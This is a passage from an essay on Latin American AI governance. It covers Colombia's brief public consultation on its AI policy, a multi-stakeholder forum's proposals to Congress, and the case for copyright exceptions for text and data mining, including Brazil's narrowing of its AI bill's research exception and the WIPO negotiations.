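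Colombian law requires public authorities to consult the public, with few exceptions. But Camacho Gutiérrez points out that the minimum requirements for consultation are hard to enforce when the document is soft law, and that the guides on how to consult are also soft law. The weakness Karisma saw in ethics principles therefore also affects the procedure for writing them.

### Nine days in August 2024

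Petro's government had a chance to do better with its national AI policy. A minister announced joint work on it in January 2024. The draft for public comment, Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), is dated 6 August and labelled the second version. The public had until 15 August to respond.

Karisma and its allies wrote to the government on the day the draft came out. They complained that officials had worked on it for more than seven months, while civil society had less than a working week to comment. This slightly understated the comment period, which lasted nine days, about six of them working days even with a public holiday on 7 August. That is still very little time for several organisations to read a national policy, consult their members and agree on a response. The groups asked for an extension to 28 August, citing the fifteen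 calendar days that Colombia allows for comment on drafts awaiting the president's signature.

Karisma had attended a government consultation on 22 May, but according to the letter it dealt narrowly with implementation and left no room for the organisations' wider concerns. By the standard of the 2017 guide this was the wrong order, since officials had asked how to carry out the policy before hearing what people thought it should be.

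Lack of time is not a convincing excuse, because CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) came out six months after the deadline for comments and contains 106 actions that run to 2030. Another two weeks for comments would hardly have delayed it. The episode supports Botero's column, but the letter came from Karisma and its co-signatories, not from Botero.

### The multi-party forum

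The universities of Los Andes and Externado had meanwhile set up their own alternative, a forum called the Mesa Multiactor. It began in October 2023 and had held twelve sessions by March 2026, with more than 500 participants. Its sessions mixed sectors, which addressed a complaint in Camacho Gutiérrez's interviews that civil society and industry each usually talk among themselves.

Botero spoke on 13 March 2025 at the eighth session, held at the ombudsman's headquarters. The Universidad de los Andes programme lists her after the ombudsman's delegate for digital rights and just before the organisers' explanation of how the participants would work. Her participation shows that she supported this kind of meeting, but the programme gives no title for her talk and doesn't indicate what she argued.

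The forum first tried to draft proposals together on 29 October 2025, when it took up the government's main AI bill. Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor's *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026) describes how eight groups discussed different parts of the bill for about an hour and a half, after which a spokesperson for each had five minutes to report. Participants could also file their own proposals. A legislator can learn much more from the results than from a spreadsheet in which officials defend their draft, because the organisers arranged the proposals article by article, marked each as a group consensus or an individual view, stated what type of participant it came from, and pointed out disagreements, including one over quotas for human participation in work.

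Consultation of this kind tends to favour people who are paid to attend, and a family that has lost its Sisbén benefit is unlikely to take part. The October session ran on Zoom on a Wednesday from 2 p.m. until almost 6 p.m. More than 200 people had registered, but 135 were connected at the start and 35 at the end. Nobody signed up for the group on definitions, although Karisma had considered the definition of AI a basic flaw in an earlier bill. Contributors of additional material in March 2026 included the national banking association, a Bogotá oversight body and several university centres.

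The organisers' labels partly remedy this, because they show Congress when a proposal comes from industry and when a whole group supports it. But the forum works under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it. The submission therefore omits most names, so a legislator may learn that a company wants an article changed without learning which company. The rule probably makes officials and firms more candid, but it also leaves the forum with somewhat less of the transparency that its members ask of the state.

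Fundación Karisma's better answer to the problem of organised groups is to look for the people a system affects. Its recommendations for regulating Sisbén and the related household registry include the participation and empowerment of communities in poverty. This is easier for one system than for AI in general. An official can find people whom Sisbén has classified and ask them about the survey, the letter they received and the office where they complained. They do not need an opinion on the definition of AI to answer. Botero's preference for regulating by use therefore also helps with participation, though each new rule would need its own round of meetings.

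The forum was also slow, taking two years to reach its first drafting session and almost five more months to send its proposals to Congress, on 26 March 2026. But it did not hold up the bill, which lapsed in June without a debate. After the October session, the bill's rapporteurs published a revised text, so the forum's proposals referred to an outdated version. The coordinators added a comparison of the two versions, but the participants never had a session on the revised text, which legislators were due to debate.

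## Copyright and unequal conditions for research

Botero's main English text on AI policy is about copyright, the field she started in. In *Latin American AI Strategies Can Tackle Copyright as a Legal Risk*, Botero (2024) argues that governments in the region should let researchers analyse copyrighted works by computer without first getting permission. This fits her advice to regulate uses one at a time, since the proposal covers a single activity, not AI in general. Her 2022 slides listed science, and how to make it serve everyone's development, among the subjects that need rules.

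Botero joined a Carnegie panel in May 2024. *AI Governance for the Global Majority* (Anthony, Noor and colleagues, 2024), the event page, gives the panel's premise that most of the people shaping AI governance come from rich countries and that their principles may not work elsewhere without more attention to local priorities. The page does not record what Botero said. A better guide to her views is her slides from the same month for the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, *Derechos Digitales (derecho de autor y derecho a investigar)*, which repeat the article's argument in Spanish.

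### Why text and data mining needs copies

Text and data mining (TDM) means using a computer to find patterns in large bodies of text, images or data. A person can read articles in a library without copying them, but a computer has to download the files, store them and usually convert them into a form it can compare, making copies at each step. Copyright owners generally control copying, so the researcher needs their permission or a legal exception, even if nobody reads the copies.

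Copyright usually doesn't protect the information researchers look for. Allan Rocha de Souza, writing for the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco, gives the example of a Van Gogh painting. Its dimensions, colours and the contrast between those colours are information about the painting, separate from the artistic expression that copyright covers. But a computer normally has to copy the painting to extract this information.

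Botero opens with the example of BlueDot, a Canadian digital health company that mined news reports and scientific publications, found early signs of the coronavirus in Wuhan, and alerted its customers in December 2019, before the World Health Organization warned the public. Latin American researchers do similar work. Schirru (2024), in *Derecho de Autor y TDM en LATAM*, mentions projects on disinformation and on schistosomiasis, a neglected parasitic disease. The schistosomiasis project used open-access material, so some mining is possible under current rules, but a team that uses only such material may miss much of the literature.

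Botero defends text and data mining as part of a right to research. She argues that freedom of expression includes access to information, and that researchers exercise this freedom when they analyse existing works. Everyone else relies on their work to enjoy the results of science, which is also a right. She thinks governments have to balance copyright against these rights, without always putting research first, and that Latin American copyright laws fail to do this.

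### The biologists' photographs

Botero takes her main test case from *¿Es Legal?* (Is It Legal?), a project that compared the laws of nineteen Latin American jurisdictions. In it, a team of biologists wants to train a machine-learning model on thousands of internet images of plants and animals, then build an application that recognises species. The project concluded that this would be illegal in eighteen jurisdictions and that its legality was uncertain in Cuba.

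In the United States, the biologists might be able to rely on fair use, a flexible doctrine under which courts consider factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In the European Union, Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 copyright directive would allow the training. Article 3 covers research organisations and heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies, but lets copyright owners opt out. The same project would therefore become legal if the team moved from Bogotá to Barcelona. In Colombia, the team would have to trace thousands of photographers, many of them anonymous, and ask each for permission.

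The comparison is limited because, as Botero explains in her slides, the analysts considered only the text of each country's copyright laws. They did not examine how courts apply those laws or whether owners sue, and her article gives no example of a lawsuit against a Latin American researcher. The risk of a lawsuit may still discourage researchers. In *Audiência Pública*, slides for a hearing on Brazil's AI bill, Schirru quoted a 2021 study by Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, who found that data mining made up a smaller share of research output in countries where academics need the owner's express consent. They inferred that copyright exceptions increase such research. That is plausible, but the countries that passed exceptions may already have been the most interested in data mining.

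The European rules also have problems. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, says that uncertainty about the scope of both articles is hurting public-interest research, and that there is no agreed standard for opting out. It also calls for Article 3 to state clearly that researchers may share the datasets they mined. Without that clarification, the biologists could train their model in Barcelona but might not be able to share the photographs with another team that wanted to check their results.

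### Borrowed restrictions and missing exceptions

Botero traces the gap to how international copyright law developed. The treaties require governments to give copyright owners a minimum level of protection but leave most exceptions to national law, so a government that does nothing further protects owners without giving users those exceptions. She cites research by Sean Flynn and Michael Palmedo, who found that high-income countries give users more freedom than developing countries do, and that the difference has grown since the early 1990s. She found that Ecuador's legislation was the only one in Latin America to mention TDM, and it only shields library and archive officials from liability.

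Botero sees a warning in the treatment of digital security researchers, who look for flaws in software. They may have to copy some of its code or get around a technical lock, and copyright law can forbid both. She quotes a 2021 explanation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of how this became a particular problem in developing countries. Some had signed free trade agreements that committed them to strict rules against breaking such locks, inspired by the first version of a US law. The United States later improved its law, but these countries rarely updated theirs.

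This is the best example in her work of an imported framework doing harm. She objects that governments copied a restriction and then missed the corrections to it, not that the rule is foreign. She proposes borrowing more, by adopting exceptions like those of richer countries and adapting them to local conditions. That is compatible with Karisma's criticism of bill 200, which was mainly about what the borrowed text left out. Borrowing is also easier to justify here than in the case of police cameras, because biologists in Bogotá and Barcelona need to use similar photographs in similar ways.

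Botero accepts that Latin American governments could have written copyright exceptions long ago, since the treaties leave these to national law, and she recommends that they use their national AI strategies to start. The Latin American Civil Society Alliance for Fair Access to Knowledge, a regional coalition, had reviewed the state of these strategies in nineteen countries. Six had a strategy: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay. Mexico was writing one, and Ecuador was doing a preliminary diagnosis. Five of these eight countries treated intellectual property as relevant, but only Brazil mentioned text and data mining.

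A strategy cannot make the biologists' copies legal, so Botero also recommends a model clause that the Alliance drafted for national copyright laws. The clause covers computational analysis of any kind of work for any research use, and it is compatible with fair uses. It also protects researchers against contracts and technical locks. For example, a publisher that sells a university access to its journals could not use the subscription terms to forbid mining them. The Alliance expects countries to revise the clause. They would need to, because a regional template still comes from outside each country, and Botero's demand for public participation applies to it too.

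### Brazil narrows its exception

Brazil was Botero's model for the region. Its 2021 AI strategy briefly noted the need for a text and data mining exception, and a committee of jurists then drafted one for the Senate after public hearings and 102 written submissions. The exception became Article 42 of the country's general AI bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023). It allowed research and journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries to mine works as far as their purpose required. They could not do so simply to reproduce or display the originals, to compete with their normal sale, or in a way that unjustifiably harmed the owners' economic interests. Botero liked the openness of listing institutions instead of defining who counts as a researcher.

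According to the Senado Federal's record, the Senate approved a revised bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March. *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the new copyright section. The exception, now Article 63, includes educational institutions but no longer mentions journalism. It requires lawful access, rules out commercial purposes, and excludes institutions linked to a for-profit organisation that supplies AI systems. Outside the exception, copyright owners may forbid the use of their works, and AI developers must pay for the works they use.

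Biologists at a public university who gave their application away would probably qualify under either version. If they sold it, they would probably lose the protection of Article 63, the Senate's exception. The article would probably also not cover BlueDot, the example Botero uses to make her case, because it had paying customers. Journalists who mine social media posts to trace disinformation would also need a legal basis other than Article 63.

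Even this narrower exception is in doubt. In July 2026 Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute, warned that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the copyright section. She was worried about authors, but deleting the whole section would also remove the research exception. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

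In a search of the Brazilian Congress's databases in early 2025, the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *200 Bills and Counting* found fourteen AI bills that dealt with copyright. Six would make training on protected works subject to the owner's exclusive rights and six would require payment (a bill could do both). Only bill 2338 addressed exceptions for research. Brazil's experience supports Botero's view that a strategy can put TDM on the agenda, but it also shows that legislators can negotiate away much of an exception.

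### Research drops off the WIPO list

Botero wanted national reform to proceed alongside talks at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency where governments negotiate copyright treaties. In 2023 its copyright committee adopted a work programme, proposed by African countries, on copyright exceptions that prioritized preservation by heritage institutions, online education and research, and access for people with disabilities. Another WIPO committee approved 500,000 Swiss francs for a pilot project on TDM in African universities and research institutions. Botero expected TDM to be a key topic, though she warned that results at WIPO take years.

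In May 2026 the copyright committee agreed to its first text-based work on exceptions since 2018, as Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast* reports. But the plan does not include research. The chair's next document is to cover preservation, teaching and people with disabilities other than visual impairment, according to WIPO. The committee may still return to TDM, because it had earlier accepted a proposal to study how governments approach AI training and copyright, as the International Publishers Association noted. But a study would not itself create a rule protecting the biologists. The committee scheduled its next session for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

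Governments also disagree about what form an agreement should take. Brazil would accept either a binding instrument or a joint recommendation, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Breakthrough at SCCR48*. The European Union said in July 2025 that it could not support work towards binding instruments, and that WIPO should help countries improve their national laws. The EU has the kind of exception Botero wants but opposes a treaty that would oblige other countries to adopt one. Given this disagreement, her advice to start with domestic reform looks sensible.

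### Authors' consent and payment

Many authors and artists think that researchers and companies should ask permission before mining their work. In a letter to Brazilian senators, Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and others in the creative industries demanded prior authorisation and payment, and rejected new copyright exceptions. They can appeal to human rights too, because the same article of the UN covenant that recognises the right to benefit from science protects authors' moral and material interests in their work.

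Botero takes the complaint seriously in her 2022 slides. She asked how the illustrator Hollie Mengert felt after a model imitated her style, what would happen if people also exploited the imitations, and whether the makers of AI think about such things. She left open whether copyright solves the problem.

Copyright solves only part of the problem. It protects Mengert's drawings but generally not her style, so she might object to the copies someone made to train the model, but a new picture in her style may not infringe her copyright. The species-recognition model is different because it does not produce photographs and so takes no work away from photographers. Schirru makes the same distinction in his hearing slides. Research mining yields patterns and correlations, whereas a generative model can produce the same kind of thing as its training data and may replace the people who made it.

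This distinction allows a broad exception for the biologists without giving the same freedom to Mengert's imitator. Article 42 would have largely achieved this by banning uses that compete with the normal exploitation of a work. Botero mentions no such limit in her summary of the Alliance's model clause, so a legislature that adopted the clause might need to add one. It would also need a rule for later uses, such as requiring new permission when the purpose changes, because someone could train an image generator on the biologists' photographs.

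Schirru suggests charging large commercial providers of generative AI a levy and dividing the money between Brazil's science and culture funds, which could help pay for public AI research and a basic income for creative workers. He describes the idea as research in progress. The money would reach authors who belong to no collecting society and have no licensing contract, and research and education would be exempt from the levy. But authors still could not refuse the use of their work, and an illustrator in Mengert's position may care more about that than about the money.

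### Would foreign companies benefit most?

A country that already depends on foreign AI has reason to fear that a broad copyright exception would let foreign companies use its books, music and archives without paying. Botero's article does not address this fear directly. The usual reply is that these companies can already train their models in countries with more permissive laws. Copyright is territorial, so a Colombian rule about copying applies to a university in Bogotá but does not readily apply to copies on a server in California. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Promoting AI for Good in the Global South* describes a 2025 event at which Beatriz Busaniche, who chairs the Argentine foundation Vía Libre, argued for wider exceptions. She wanted local researchers to have the same access to training data as their US counterparts and to build alternatives to what she called "Predatory AI".

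The reply is convincing about research but less so about commercial training. A company that trains its models abroad still wants to sell in Brazil, and the government can charge it there, roughly as Schirru's levy would. Brazil can therefore free its own researchers without giving up payment from foreign companies.

The difficult cases are in between, where a university works with a company. The Senate's ban on links to commercial AI suppliers would make it harder for a company to get a university to do its mining, but it could also exclude a laboratory that needs a company's computers to train its model. Creative Commons wants the EU to have a research exception with no commercial restriction, to allow such partnerships. A narrower safeguard might let the company supply the computers but prevent it from keeping the dataset or using it in its own products.

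Local start-ups face a similar problem with payment. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports fears that training in Brazil could become costlier and legally riskier than in any comparable country, while musicians led by the singer Marisa Monte argue that payment is the only way to stop AI companies from exploiting their work for free. To soften the effect, the Senate's text makes the developer's size a factor in the price. It also takes account of Brazil's position as an importer by requiring payment to foreign authors who live abroad only if their own country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Brazilian developers would not have to pay authors in the United States as long as American developers paid Brazilians nothing.
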